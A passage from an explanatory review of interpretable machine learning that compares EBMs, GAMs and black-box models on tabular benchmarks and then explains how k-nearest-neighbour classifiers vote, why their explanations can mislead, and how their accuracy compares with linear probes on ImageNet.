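| Price of diamonds | Error | 1,144 | 612 | 519 | 514 |
| Noise from an aerofoil | Error | 4.74 | 1.94 | 1.45 | 1.11 |

The last three rows show root mean squared error, a typical distance between the predicted and true numbers, so lower is better. LightGBM beats the EBM by 0.002 on the first credit data set and has a quarter less error on aerofoil noise, yet each result counts as one win.

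A bank that used an EBM on these credit records would lose almost no accuracy. On the diabetes data the EBM is slightly ahead, although the difference is well within the variation between test samples. On the airline data the EBM's loss is substantial, despite the small difference in AUC. Its AUC of 0.986 means that it puts 1.4% of pairs of customers in the wrong order, compared with 0.5% for LightGBM.

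To measure such differences, Erickson and colleagues introduced a second score, improvability:

improvability = (model's error − best model's error) / model's error

For AUC, the error is 1 − AUC. If LightGBM had been the best model in both cases, the EBM's improvability would be about 1.5% on the first credit data set and 64% on the airline data. evaluma's *Distance from the Best*, the manual of a program for ranking models, recommends Elo for measuring how often a model wins and improvability for measuring how far it is from the best.

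Averaged over the 51 data sets, improvability is 30.6% for linear models, 14.4% for the EBM, 8.3% for LightGBM and 6.4% for RealMLP. Even the highest-rated model is therefore noticeably worse than the best one on a typical data set, because different models win on different data. The EBM removes most of the linear models' disadvantage. In every row of the table, moving from linear models to the EBM, which replaces fixed weights with curves and some pair terms, improves the score more than moving from the EBM to LightGBM. Researchers who use linear regression as their only interpretable model will greatly overestimate how much accuracy they must give up for interpretability.

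The results partly fit Rudin's argument that noisy outcomes favour simple models. The models nearly tie at predicting whether a borrower repays, which depends on much that no credit record contains. The EBM falls well behind on aerofoil noise, which follows from physical conditions in a wind tunnel. The coupon data don't fit the argument. The best AUC in that row is only about 0.85, so the task seems fairly noisy, but the EBM still trails the black boxes by about four points. A plausible reason is that a driver's decision depends on several things at once, such as the type of coupon, the time of day and who else is in the car, and the EBM's separate curves and pair terms cannot fully represent their combined effect.

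TabArena tests only part of Rudin's claim, which was about well-prepared data. Erickson and colleagues ran the models on the features as they found them, and acknowledge that designing better features could change the ranking. The benchmark also includes no small decision trees or short rule lists. Its only interpretable entries are the EBM, linear models and k-NN, which did badly in its plain form. The team discloses that some members helped develop competing black boxes, including RealMLP and the TabPFN family.

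### Tabular foundation models

The newest black boxes, called tabular foundation models, have widened the accuracy gap between the best black boxes and the best interpretable models. A tabular foundation model is a large neural network that its developers train in advance on a huge number of tables, many of them artificial. A bank, for example, would give the network its whole table of past applicants along with a new applicant, and the network would return a prediction in one pass, without further training on the bank's data.

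In 2025 this worked only for small tables. The version of TabPFN that Erickson and colleagues tested accepted up to 10,000 training cases and 500 features, and it beat the other models by a large margin on the 33 data sets within those limits. By June 2026, foundation models held the top four places for single models on the full leaderboard. TabPFN-3 scored 401 points more than the EBM, so it should beat the EBM on about ten data sets out of eleven. Its score was close to the 1695 points scored by AutoGluon, a program that spends four hours combining many models.

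*Beyond IID* (2026) tested how far this lead extends by comparing 11 models on 142 data sets. Foundation models did well with up to 100,000 training rows. Tuned traditional methods beat them on larger tables and on grouped data, such as when all the test patients come from hospitals absent from the training set. An organisation with a few thousand cases therefore now gives up more accuracy by choosing an EBM than it did when boosted trees were the best alternative, although the ratings alone do not measure how much more.

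### Interpretable models compared with one another

The comparison by Billa and colleagues has the variety that TabArena lacks. They tested interpretable methods on 137 regression data sets and 79 two-class data sets but included no black-box models, so their results show how much accuracy is lost by choosing one kind of interpretable model over another.

In regression, the choice of interpretable model makes a large difference to accuracy. The EBM ranked first, followed by a group that included IGANN and symbolic regression, a method that searches for a short formula to fit the data. Decision trees, k-NN and linear models came last. In classification, the EBM had only a slight advantage, and the results of most other methods overlapped too much to rank them reliably. The team measured eight properties of the classification data sets, including their size and how much the classes overlap,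 but could not reliably predict which classifier would do best. Developers who need a classifier may therefore lose little accuracy by choosing the one their users find easiest to read, but they have to try several.

The study also bears on Rudin's objection that Breiman used a mediocre tree program. It included GOSDT, a program from her own research group that searches for the best small tree. GOSDT's trees were much smaller than the standard ones and about as accurate, though the standard trees had a slight advantage. GOSDT also took up to 100 times as long to train. A better tree program therefore seems unlikely to have closed the nine-point gap on Breiman's letters data, although Billa and colleagues limited the standard trees to six levels and tested only problems with two classes.

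### A spline model on 300 data sets

Dimitriadis and colleagues compared a new GAM with more models than any of these studies did. Its curves are built from splines, which are short pieces of line or cubic curve joined at fixed points called knots. Each feature gets coarse curves with 4 knots, medium ones with 16 and fine ones with 64, and the model learns how to weight them. It also has a term for every possible pair of features. They tested it on TALENT, a collection of 300 data sets with published results for about 30 other models.

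The spline model finished 7th of 32 in both binary and multiclass classification. In regression it finished 11th of 29, just outside the top third that the paper claims. The team did not tune it, so it might have done better. But it was on average only slightly more accurate than a plain neural network, and the TALENT collection is weak, since only 39 of its 300 data sets met Erickson and colleagues' criteria. The result is good evidence that a GAM can compete with these models, but its exact rankings are less informative.

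The more surprising result concerns distribution shift, where new cases differ from the training cases. Dimitriadis and colleagues took regression data sets with only numerical features, cut a connected region out of the middle of each, trained on the rest, and tested on the missing cases. In a table of house prices, for instance, this could mean removing all the flats of medium size and medium age. A search program moved the region around until a simple model predicted its cases very poorly.

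They then compared their GAM with LightGBM on the 22 data sets where the test was informative. They measured R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a model accounts for, which falls below zero if the model does worse than always predicting the average. The GAM's R² fell by less than LightGBM's on 18 of the 22, and its advantage averaged 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.49). This is probably because a smooth curve carries a trend across the gap, whereas a tree can only extend the values it learned at the edges.

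The average overstates the usual advantage. Two data sets, on laptop prices and treasury rates, supply more than 60% of the total, and the median advantage is 0.12. The researchers compared against only LightGBM and created the gaps artificially. A neural network is also smooth and might have done as well. Still, the usual comparisons draw training and test cases from the same source, so they would not show this kind of benefit. A hospital that expects its patient population to change may value that benefit more than an extra 0.002 of AUC.

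Billa and colleagues tried another kind of shift by training models without one quarter of the range of outcomes and testing them on that quarter. The EBM, symbolic regression and IGANN still ranked highest, but the standard decision trees dropped in the ranking, so evidently not all readable models are robust.

### Is a GAM with many pair terms still interpretable?

Some of the GAMs' accuracy comes from pair terms, which capture how two features act together but make the models harder to read. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that their model did worse without pair terms on all the data sets they tried. IGANN's developers had reported that it could beat the EBM. Billa and colleagues, whose ranking disagrees, attribute the difference to the earlier study's use of an EBM without pair terms.

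A model with *d* features has *d*(*d* − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is 45 for ten features and 780 for forty. Earlier methods choose a limited number of useful pairs, but the spline model includes them all and uses a penalty to shrink the unneeded ones. A person can still plot each term, as a curve for one feature or a coloured map for two, so the model remains decomposable in Lipton's sense. But with forty features, a loan officer who wants to know how much an applicant's score would rise if she paid off some debt may have to consult the curve for debt and 39 maps that also involve debt.

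An additive model can still be too complex for people to follow. Boosted trees limited to two tests on the way to any leaf also add up to a set of curves and pair terms, whether there are ten trees or a thousand. A GAM with five well-chosen pairs is still readable, but one with hundreds is closer to a black box, even if its diagrams are good. Benchmarks that report only "EBM" or "GAM" therefore omit the number of terms in the accurate version, which readers need to judge whether they could follow it.

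The diagrams can also mislead. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted their model's curves for four data sets and judged that the trends made sense, but some curves and maps had pronounced bumps in regions without training cases. The plots represent the model accurately, since it would use those bumps to predict a new case there. A reader who did not know where the data were could easily mistake the bumps for facts about the world, so the team prints the training cases on the same plots.

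Kruschel and colleagues tried to score interpretability by the form of the model, using six properties: additivity, sparsity, linearity, smoothness, monotonicity and whether people can visualise it. GAMs scored well and decision trees scored low. Billa and colleagues find the low score for trees counter-intuitive. A scale that gives higher scores to additive and smooth models will favour GAMs over trees.

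Two earlier studies measured interpretability with human participants instead. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could anticipate a model's output and pick out its most important feature in two public-policy settings. Participants found black boxes with post-hoc explanations about as understandable as interpretable models, and extra information sometimes confused them. In *Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!*, Herm and colleagues (2022) also found that users' ratings did not follow the smooth trade-off curve in the familiar diagrams. Both studies suggest that a model's type is not a reliable guide to its interpretability. However, they measured what people understood or felt they understood, not whether the explanations were faithful to the model.

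### Sending hard cases to a black box

Developers can combine both kinds of model in a hybrid, which uses an interpretable model for the cases it handles well and a black box for the rest. For example, a bank might use a GAM's prediction when the GAM puts an applicant's chance of repayment above 80% or below 20%, and use boosted trees for the applicants in between.

Invented numbers can illustrate how this affects the trade-off. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 applicants are easy, and each model predicts correctly for 95% of them. Another 200 are harder, and the GAM predicts correctly for 70% of these and the black box for 75%. For the last 100, the GAM is correct for 55% and the black box for 75%.

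| Cases the black box decides | Share decided by the GAM | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 86% |
| The hardest 100 | 90% | 88% |
| The hardest 300 | 70% | 89% |
| All | 0% | 89% |

The trade-off becomes a curve, and the bank can choose a point on it. Here, letting the black box decide the first 100 cases brings two-thirds of the possible improvement, and going beyond 300 adds nothing. If the hard cases were hard because their outcomes are largely random, the black box would do no better on them than the GAM, and the bank would lose explanations without gaining accuracy.

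A hybrid's GAM also passes borderline applicants on to the less interpretable model, so the people with the most reason to ask why the bank turned them down don't get the GAM's explanation.

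## How does a classifier that decides by past cases work?

A k-nearest neighbours (k-NN) classifier finds the past cases most similar to a new one and predicts the most common label among them, whether the new case is easy or borderline. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (Chen and Shah, 2018) traces the idea to Alhazen's *Book of Optics*, from the early 11th century, which used it to explain how people recognise objects. Plain k-NN did badly in the comparisons on tabular data, and much of the current interest in it comes from neural networks, whose embeddings can give a far better measure of similarity than raw features such as pixels.

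### From stored cases to a vote

Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues (2024), in *Towards flexible perception with visual memory*, describe an image classifier of this kind. It works in five steps:

1. The developers run every training image through a neural network and store its embedding together with its label. The network's weights stay fixed from here on.
2. When a new image arrives, they run it through the same network to get its embedding.
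3. They measure the distance between the new embedding and each stored one. They use cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It is 0 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.
4. They retrieve the *k* stored cases with the smallest distances.
5. They give each retrieved case a weight, add up the weights for each label, and predict the label with the largest total.

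A computer can compare a new image with all 1.28 million training images of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, in one matrix multiplication. For a billion stored images, the team used a faster search program. Such programs are usually approximate and can miss a true nearest neighbour. The retrieved cases still produce the prediction, but they may not be quite the most similar ones in the store. The store holds only embeddings and labels, so a hospital that wants to show doctors the matching scans has to keep the scans too.

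Because the cases are stored outside the network, developers can change the classifier without retraining the network. Geirhos and colleagues added 64 new classes just by storing labelled examples of them. Deleting a case removes it from all future votes, but if the embedding network was trained on that case, some of its influence remains in the network's weights.

The votes also help developers find bad cases. The team classified each training image by its neighbours among the other training images, and counted how often each neighbour voted for a wrong label. Giving the unreliable neighbours less weight made the classifier slightly more accurate. In one example, five neighbours looked sensible but had four different labels, and reducing the weight of two corrected the prediction.

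### Weighting the votes

The simplest rule is plurality voting, which gives every neighbour a weight of 1. The other rules that Geirhos and colleagues compared give closer neighbours more weight. For a neighbour at distance *d*, the weights are:

- distance voting: e^(−d)
- softmax voting: e^(−d/τ), divided by the sum of the same quantity over all *k* neighbours
- rank voting: 1/(2 + rank), where the closest neighbour has rank 1

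The constant τ, called the temperature, controls how fast the softmax weights fall with distance. A very low temperature gives nearly all the weight to the nearest case, and a very high one weights the cases almost equally. Researchers usually set it to 0.07, and the team found that other values performed worse.

Suppose a hospital's archive returns five scans for a new tumour, at these invented distances:

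| Neighbour | Distance | Plurality | Distance voting | Softmax (τ = 0.07) | Rank voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, malignant | 0.10 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.333 |
| 2, malignant | 0.12 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.250 |
| 3, benign | 0.20 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.200 |
| 4, benign | 0.22 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.167 |
| 5, benign | 0.25 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.143 |
| Total for malignant | | 2 | 1.79 | 0.77 | 0.583 |
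| Total for benign | | 3 | 2.40 | 0.23 | 0.510 |

Plurality and distance voting predict "benign", while softmax and rank voting predict "malignant". Softmax voting depends on the distances themselves, whereas rank voting uses only their order. If the five scans had been at 0.20, 0.21, 0.22, 0.23 and 0.24, softmax would have narrowly favoured "benign", but rank voting would still have predicted "malignant". A doctor who sees the five scans without their weights could reasonably think the system had contradicted itself.

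The number of neighbours, *k*, also matters. A small *k* can let one mislabelled or unusual case decide the vote, while a large *k* can bring in cases that may have little in common with the new one. *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension* (Kpotufe, 2011) describes this as a balance between two sources of error, one roughly proportional to 1/*k* and the other to the squared distance of the *k*th neighbour. On ImageNet, Geirhos and colleagues found that the accuracy of plurality, distance and softmax voting eventually fell as they added neighbours, because distant cases kept too much weight. With rank voting, accuracy rose and then levelled off.

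### What unlimited data would guarantee

In 1967, Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved that even a single nearest neighbour is a surprisingly good guide if there are enough past cases. Let R be the lowest error rate that any rule could reach with the given features, which is the irreducible error. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, gives their limit for two classes. As the number of stored cases grows without end, the error rate of 1-NN approaches a value that is

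at most 2R(1 − R)

If R is 10%, 1-NN is wrong at most 18% of the time.

Suppose that 10% of tumours with certain measurements are malignant. The best rule always predicts "benign" for them and is wrong 10% of the time. With unlimited data, the nearest stored tumour has almost identical measurements, so it also has a 10% chance of being malignant. 1-NN is wrong whenever one of the two tumours is malignant and the other is benign, which happens (0.1 × 0.9) + (0.9 × 0.1) = 18% of the time.

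The error reaches 18% only if every case is equally uncertain. If instead a fifth of the tumours are equally likely to belong to either class and the rest are certain, R is still 10%, but 1-NN also has an error of 10%, because any rule gets half of the uncertain tumours wrong. When every case has a 10% chance of belonging to the less likely class, using more neighbours lowers the limit from 18% with one neighbour to 12.2% with three and 10.7% with five.

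Cover and Hart assumed that the chance of each class changes smoothly between similar cases, apart from rare jumps. Devroye proved the result without this assumption, for all distributions of cases. But R depends on the features. If an embedding leaves out something that separates malignant from benign tumours, R goes up, and storing more scans won't lower it. The theorem also doesn't specify how many cases are enough.

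### Why many features cause trouble

With many features, the number of cases that k-NN needs can become impossibly large, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. Kpotufe studied k-NN for predicting a number, such as the probability that a tumour is malignant, which k-NN estimates as the share of neighbours that are malignant. If the data really vary in *d* independent directions, the lowest squared error that anyone can guarantee shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/(2+d)), where *n* is the number of cases. Halving that error takes four times as much data when *d* is 2, 64 times as much when *d* is 10, and about two quadrillion times as much when *d* is 100.

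The distances also become less informative. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues proved in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* that, under broad conditions, the distance to the nearest case approaches the distance to the farthest as the number of features grows. In their experiments, this could happen with as few as 10 to 15 features.

When cases have many features, the nearest past case may be barely closer than the others, because a squared distance is a sum over all the features. Two cases may differ a lot on some features and little on others, but over many features these differences average out to about the same total for every pair. If the features vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1, the squared distance between two random cases typically varies by 12% of its average with 100 features, and by only about 1% with 10,000. If the nearest case is at distance 1.00 and most of the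 others are at 1.02, a little noise in the measurements will change which case is nearest.

Beyer and colleagues also described exceptions. If all the features rise and fall together, the cases lie on a line and the problem has only one dimension. Kpotufe showed more generally that the error of k-NN depends on the number of directions in which cases vary near the new one, which may be far smaller than the number of features. For example, photographs of a cup on a turntable contain thousands of pixel values but differ only in the cup's angle.

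Raw pixels are still not a good basis for k-NN. If the camera moves slightly, almost every pixel changes, and the new picture of the cup may be closer to a picture of a bowl than to the old picture of the cup. The cases need a representation that small shifts like this barely affect.

Another exception occurs when each class forms a tight cluster and the new case falls inside one, because the members of that cluster are then clearly closer than everything else. A good embedding produces such clusters. It usually still describes each case with hundreds of numbers, so it helps mainly by rearranging the cases and only partly by using fewer numbers.

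Beyer and colleagues say that the right answer to a query in clustered data is the whole cluster, because the differences within it become meaningless as the number of dimensions grows. An embedding can therefore make the vote very reliable while leaving it almost arbitrary which malignant tumour ranks first, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the nearest case as an explanation.

### How training makes distances useful

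Developers often get an embedding from a network trained as an ordinary classifier. Its last layer gives each class a probability, and training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which is −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability given to the true class. The loss is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.11 when *p* is 0.9. After training, the developers ignore the last layer and use its inputs as the embedding.

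Other methods need no class labels. Among the networks that Geirhos and colleagues used, DINOv2 learned to produce similar embeddings for different crops of the same photograph, and CLIP learned to match photographs with their captions.

k-NN may classify poorly with an embedding even if a network's last layer can separate the classes in it. Suppose each scan's embedding has two numbers, and the last layer predicts "malignant" whenever the first is above zero and ignores the second. A new scan is at (1, 0). The archive contains a malignant scan at (1, 5) and a benign one at (−1, 0). The network correctly predicts "malignant". But 1-NN includes the irrelevant second number when it measures distance, which puts the malignant scan 5 units away and the benign one only 2, so it predicts "benign".

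One remedy is to learn the distance as well. Chen and Shah mention Mahalanobis distances, which weight the numbers and their combinations, and Siamese networks, which train on pairs of cases. In the example, a weight of zero on the second number would reduce the malignant scan's distance to 0.

Vats, Wilkerson and colleagues, in *Learning Case Features with Proxy-Guided Deep Neural Networks*, changed the training of the embedding instead. They could not train directly on the accuracy of the neighbours' vote. A tiny change to the network's weights usually leaves the vote as it was, so gradient descent, the standard training method, gets no indication of which way to adjust them. As a substitute they added a triplet loss to the usual cross-entropy. Each triplet consists of an anchor image, a positive image from the same class and a negative image from another class, and the loss is

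max(0, d(anchor, positive) − d(anchor, negative) + m)

The margin *m* is how much farther away the negative image has to be than the positive one. If the positive is at distance 0.5, the negative is at 0.6 and the margin is 0.2, the loss is 0.1. Training then moves the positive closer and the negative farther away until the gap is at least 0.2.

On photographs of 50 kinds of animal, k-NN with these features was right 88.7% of the time, compared with 87.4% for the team's best earlier system, which had no triplet loss. But on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, it was no more accurate than the network by itself. Vats and colleagues suspect that similarity is hard to define in CIFAR-10 because two images of birds may differ in species, colour, pose and scale.

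Triplet training also does little to make the nearest case resemble the new one in ways that a person would recognise. Vats and colleagues picked the positive image at random from the anchor's class, so in a class of birds the loss draws a sparrow towards an ostrich as strongly as towards another sparrow. A network that mapped every malignant tumour to one point and every benign tumour to another, far away, would have zero triplet loss. k-NN would then classify perfectly, but the order of neighbours within a class would be arbitrary. Class labels do not record how alike two cases are, so ranking cases by likeness would require other training data, such as doctors' judgements of which scans look most alike.

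### The older tradition of case-based reasoning

k-NN carries out only part of what researchers in case-based reasoning have studied since well before deep learning. Their standard cycle has four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. An estate agent who prices a house might retrieve a similar recent sale, reuse its price, revise it upwards for an extra bedroom, and retain the new sale in her records once she knows what the house fetched. A k-NN classifier retrieves cases and reuses their labels, usually without revising anything. Pradeep, Wijekoon and Caro Martínez (2025), in *Empowering Explainable Artificial Intelligence Through Case-Based Reasoning*, survey ways of building explanations into all four steps. *CogCBR*, a 2026 system that screens people for neurodegenerative diseases by how they walk, still follows the cycle. It replaces most of the revision with a vote weighted towards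 closer cases, because clinicians find it hard to state explicit rules for adapting an old case to a new patient.

Case-based reasoning assumes that similar problems have similar solutions. Leake (2022), in *Case-Based Explanation*, thinks this assumption suits house prices better than car accidents, which depend heavily on chance. Telling a customer that a very similar driver crashed gives her little reason to accept a higher insurance premium.

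### When the neighbours' vote is the decision

The similar cases shown to a user may have played very different roles in the prediction. If the prediction is their weighted vote, then those cases and weights produced the answer, and a user can check the sum. In *The Case Against Case-Based Explanation*, Dodge (2022) opposes explaining models by similar cases in general, but he accepts that such explanations are sound for k-NN, meaning they contain nothing untrue about the model.

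The user can also work out what the classifier would have predicted with a different archive. In the example with five scans, rank voting predicted "malignant". If the hospital deleted the nearest scan because it was mislabelled, the other four would move up one rank and a sixth scan would join them. The prediction would change to "benign" whatever the sixth scan's label, because the malignant total would be at most 0.476 and the benign total at least 0.617.

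This kind of explanation works only if there are few neighbours. Chen and Shah point out that random forests and boosted trees are also weighted nearest-neighbour methods, because trees in effect learn a distance under which cases in the same leaf are close. One could therefore present a forest's prediction as a vote of past cases too, but there might be thousands of these cases, too many for anyone to read.

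Even a list of five leaves open why the embedding network put those cases closest.

### When the network decides without the neighbours

In post-hoc explanation by similar cases, a neural network makes the prediction and a separate search finds the cases. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, call a careful version of this a twin system. The network and the search use the same data set, and the developers use a description of what the network has learned, usually a weight for each feature, to guide the search for similar cases.

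For instance, a network might predict a house's price, and its case-based twin might find past sales that match on the features that matter most to the network. Keane and Kenny closely read 90 papers on systems that combined neural networks with case-based reasoning, and only 34 described real twins. In most of the others, the network supplied features or weights and the prediction came from the neighbours.

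Caruana and colleagues' 1999 system was an early twin. Its network predicted which pneumonia patients would die. To explain a prediction, they used the activations of the network's hidden layer as an embedding of the patient and found the training patients with the most similar embeddings. A Korean group led by Shin and Park published another method in the same year. They set one feature to zero, recorded how much the network's prediction changed, and averaged the change over all the training cases. They then used this average as the feature's weight when searching for similar cases.

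A single set of weights can be wrong for a particular case. Late payments might matter a lot for applicants with new accounts and hardly at all for those with old ones, so an average weight would suit neither group. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, therefore made small changes to the new case, had the black box classify each altered version, and fitted a linear model to the results. They used the linear model's coefficients as weights for that one search. According to Keane and Kenny, however, LIME, a popular method that works in much the same way, did no better in later tests than good average weights.

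A twin can help show why a network fails. In one of Keane and Kenny's examples, a network misclassifies a handwritten 6 as a 0. Its twin retrieves training images that look like 6s but are labelled 0, which suggests that mislabelled training data caused the mistake.

However, the neighbours were not used to make the prediction and may contradict it. When they do, Dodge calls the explanation self-refuting. In an earlier study of a model that predicted reoffending, he and his colleagues found that for 16% of test cases, fewer than half of the people with identical features had the outcome the model predicted.

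How closely a twin's search follows the network determines what its retrieved cases can support. Leake distinguishes trust in an answer from trust in a system. He thinks any relevant past cases can support an answer, even if the search for them had nothing to do with the network. If four of five similar tumours were malignant, that is some evidence that this one is too. But only cases selected by the network's own criteria can help a user judge the network itself. This seems right, and it means that neighbours that contradict the network's answer are a useful warning that it may be wrong. If a developer shows only the neighbours that agree with the network, users lose that warning, and the display looks equally convincing for right and wrong predictions.

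### When a further network reads the neighbours

A retrieval-augmented classifier feeds the retrieved cases to another network, which makes the prediction. Geirhos and colleagues tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that accepts images and text. They gave it the new photograph together with the 50 nearest neighbours and their labels, and asked it for the new label. (Prototype networks, which compare an input with a limited set of examples inside the network, are a different design again.)

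The retrieved cases are inputs to the model here, so they are more likely to explain the prediction than cases that a twin finds separately. They matter as a group, since Gemini was right 88.5% of the time with the neighbours and 69.6% with the photograph alone. But Gemini applied no fixed voting rule, so it could have followed the majority, copied one neighbour's label, or overruled all 50 because of something in the photograph. Tabular foundation models are even harder to explain this way, because they take in a whole table of past cases and there is no short list to show.

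The system can present these cases as ones the network had available, but not as support for its answer or as an account of how it used them. Developers can learn more by removing one case and running the network again. If the answer changes, the case mattered, but if it stays the same, the case may still have mattered together with others. Testing every combination is impractical, because 50 cases have more than a quadrillion.

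## Do classifiers that retrieve similar images keep their accuracy?

Image classifiers that decide by a vote of similar past images, known as k-nearest-neighbor (k-NN) classifiers, keep most, but not all, of their accuracy. On ImageNet, they usually score about three percentage points below a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on a fixed embedding. For each class, the probe learns a weight for every number in the embedding and adds up the weighted numbers. People cannot read those weights as they would read a credit score, because the numbers in an embedding mean nothing to them. k-NN can use the same embedding and also show which stored images decided the answer, so comparing it with a linear probe is a fair way to measure how much accuracy the vote loses.

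### k-NN and a linear probe on the same embedding

*Revisiting a kNN-based Image Classification System with High-capacity Storage* (Nakata, Ng and colleagues, 2022) reported 79.8% accuracy on ImageNet with a k-NN vote. Geirhos and colleagues later reached 83.6% with embeddings from DINOv2 ViT-L/14, a network with 300 million parameters. A linear probe on the same embeddings scores 86.3%. On the 50,000 images used to measure these scores, their vote makes about 1,350 more errors than the probe, an increase of a fifth.

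The search for neighbours causes few of these errors. With the best embedding Geirhos and colleagues tried, almost 98% of test images had at least one image of the right class among their 100 nearest neighbours. So for roughly one test image in seven, the right class was among the neighbours but another class got more votes. Voting was more accurate than copying the label of the nearest image, which gave the right class 81.1% of the time.

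The vote is also a good guide to how far to trust a prediction. The team found that the share of the 100 nearest neighbours belonging to the most common class was well calibrated, meaning that it matched how often the prediction was right. But the linear classifier's probabilities were well calibrated too, so calibration is no reason to prefer k-NN.

### Giving unreliable images less weight

Geirhos and colleagues recovered a little under a fifth of the lost accuracy by giving unreliable stored images less weight. If a stored image contributed to *v* wrong decisions on the training set, and *v* is above zero, they multiply its vote by

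1.75 / (1 + v)

An image keeps 88% of its vote after contributing to one wrong decision, 16% after ten, and 2% after a hundred. This weighting raised k-NN accuracy from 83.6% to 84.1%. Deleting the 26,257 worst images, about 2% of those stored, raised it only to 83.7%.

In the earlier example of five tumour scans, rank voting predicted "malignant" by 0.583 to 0.510. If the nearest scan had contributed to three wrong decisions and the other four to none, its vote would fall from 0.333 to 0.146, and the prediction would change to "benign". A doctor could still check this result, because the calculation adds only one multiplication per scan.

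However, a low weight doesn't prove that a stored case has the wrong label. A correctly labelled case of a rare tumour may look much like a common one, and so contribute to wrong decisions about patients with the common kind. If a hospital reduced the case's weight for that reason, the system could lose its best precedent for the next patient with the rare kind.

### When a vision-language model makes the decision

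The version of the system that beats the linear probe has Gemini 1.5 Flash read the 50 nearest neighbours instead of taking a vote. Its accuracy is 88.5%, 2.2 points above the probe's. Gemini scored 69.6% without the neighbours, and some of the improvement may come from the label names, since a model given only the photograph has to guess which of several possible names ImageNet uses.

Developers therefore have to choose between the two versions. Gemini is over four points more accurate than the vote, which is right 84.1% of the time at best. But a user can check the vote's sum, while the list of neighbours doesn't show how Gemini used them. Gemini is also a far more complicated black box than the linear probe.

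### Unfamiliar images

The loss of accuracy can be much larger when the new images differ from the stored ones. Geirhos and colleagues tested their system on five variants of ImageNet and compared it with the linear-probe scores from the original DINOv2 paper. They also tried a much larger store that included images from JFT, a collection of billions of images.

| Test images | Linear probe | k-NN, ImageNet store | k-NN, JFT store | Gemini with ImageNet neighbours |
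|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A: deliberately difficult photographs | 71.3% | 58.8% | 61.1% | 68.4% |
| ImageNet-R: artistic and other renditions | 74.4% | 62.8% | 73.7% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch: drawings | 59.3% | 61.5% | 68.0% | 72.5% |
| ImageNet-V2: newly collected photographs | 78.0% | 75.6% | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet-ReaL: the usual photographs, relabelled | 89.5% | 87.1% | 88.2% | 89.9% |

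k-NN loses 2.4 points on V2 and ReaL, the two sets that most resemble ordinary ImageNet, which is about as much as usual. It loses 12.5 points on the difficult photographs. It gains 2.2 points on the drawings but loses 11.6 on the artistic renditions, so the gain doesn't extend to artwork in general.

Geirhos and colleagues looked at four randomly chosen errors on ImageNet-A and found that the neighbours seemed sensible. In one case, the system predicted a type of fence where the official label was "teddy bear". They suggest that some labels are wrong. That may well be true, but it cannot easily explain a difference of 12.5 points, because the linear probe was scored against the same labels. Even Gemini with the neighbours does worse than the probe on ImageNet-A.

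The JFT store improves k-NN on all five sets, most of all on the renditions. However, this makes the comparison with the probe uneven, because developers could also train a probe on the additional images. The team also labelled these images with the predictions of another neural network, ViT-22B, instead of using JFT's own labels. A user who looks at one of them as a precedent therefore sees a label predicted by another black box, whereas a hospital's archive might hold diagnoses confirmed by biopsy.

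### How many images the store needs

k-NN needs many stored images to reach its best accuracy. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025), in *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*, measured this with SigLIP 2, a network that learned to match images with text. They drew random subsets of the ImageNet training images and used each as the store. The table gives the accuracy for the best number of neighbours they tried.

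| Stored images per class | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 46.6% |
| 10 | 73.4% |
| 100 | 82.6% |
| 500 | 85.4% |
| All (about 1,280) | 86.6% |

Most of the benefit of a larger store comes from the first hundred images of each class. Geirhos and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising slowly as the store grew towards a billion images. The curve they fitted implies an error rate of about 15% at a billion images, compared with 16.4% with ImageNet's 1.28 million. This would still be higher than the linear probe's 13.7%, so enlarging the store is an inefficient way to recover the accuracy lost by having the retrieved images vote.

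With a better embedding, a classifier needs fewer stored images. In the same study, the large DINOv2 network needed about 70,000 stored images to match the accuracy of a network with 21 million parameters that used all 1.28 million images. A good embedding would therefore help a hospital with a small archive more than one with a huge archive.

### Whether newer embeddings close the gap

k-NN has improved a lot as embeddings have improved. Zhu, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder*, report 87.2% for k-NN with PEcore-G, a network with 1.9 billion parameters. That is higher than the linear probe's score on the older DINOv2 embeddings. Their own network, EUPE-ViT-B, reaches 84.1% with only 86 million parameters. A developer who replaces an old embedding with a new one may therefore gain more accuracy than the vote costs.

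But linear probes have improved by about as much. The fairest evidence comes from papers that report both scores for the same embedding. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports them for PEcore, the network it introduced, and for the largest DINOv2. *DINOv3* (2025) reports them for a shortened training run of DINOv2's successor. In *Growing to See*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) trained smaller networks on ImageNet alone, some with the DINOv3 method and some as masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image.

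| Embedding | Source | k-NN | Linear probe | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | Geirhos and colleagues | 83.6% | 86.3% | 2.7 |
| DINOv2-g | *Perception Encoder* | 83.5% | 86.5% | 3.0 |
| PEcore-G | *Perception Encoder* | 86.8% | 89.5% | 2.7 |
| DINOv3, shortened training | *DINOv3* | 84.6% | 87.2% | 2.6 |
| DINOv3 method, ImageNet only | Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues | 82.2% | 83.4% | 1.2 |
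| Masked autoencoder, ImageNet only | Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues | 31.4% | 60.3% | 28.9 |

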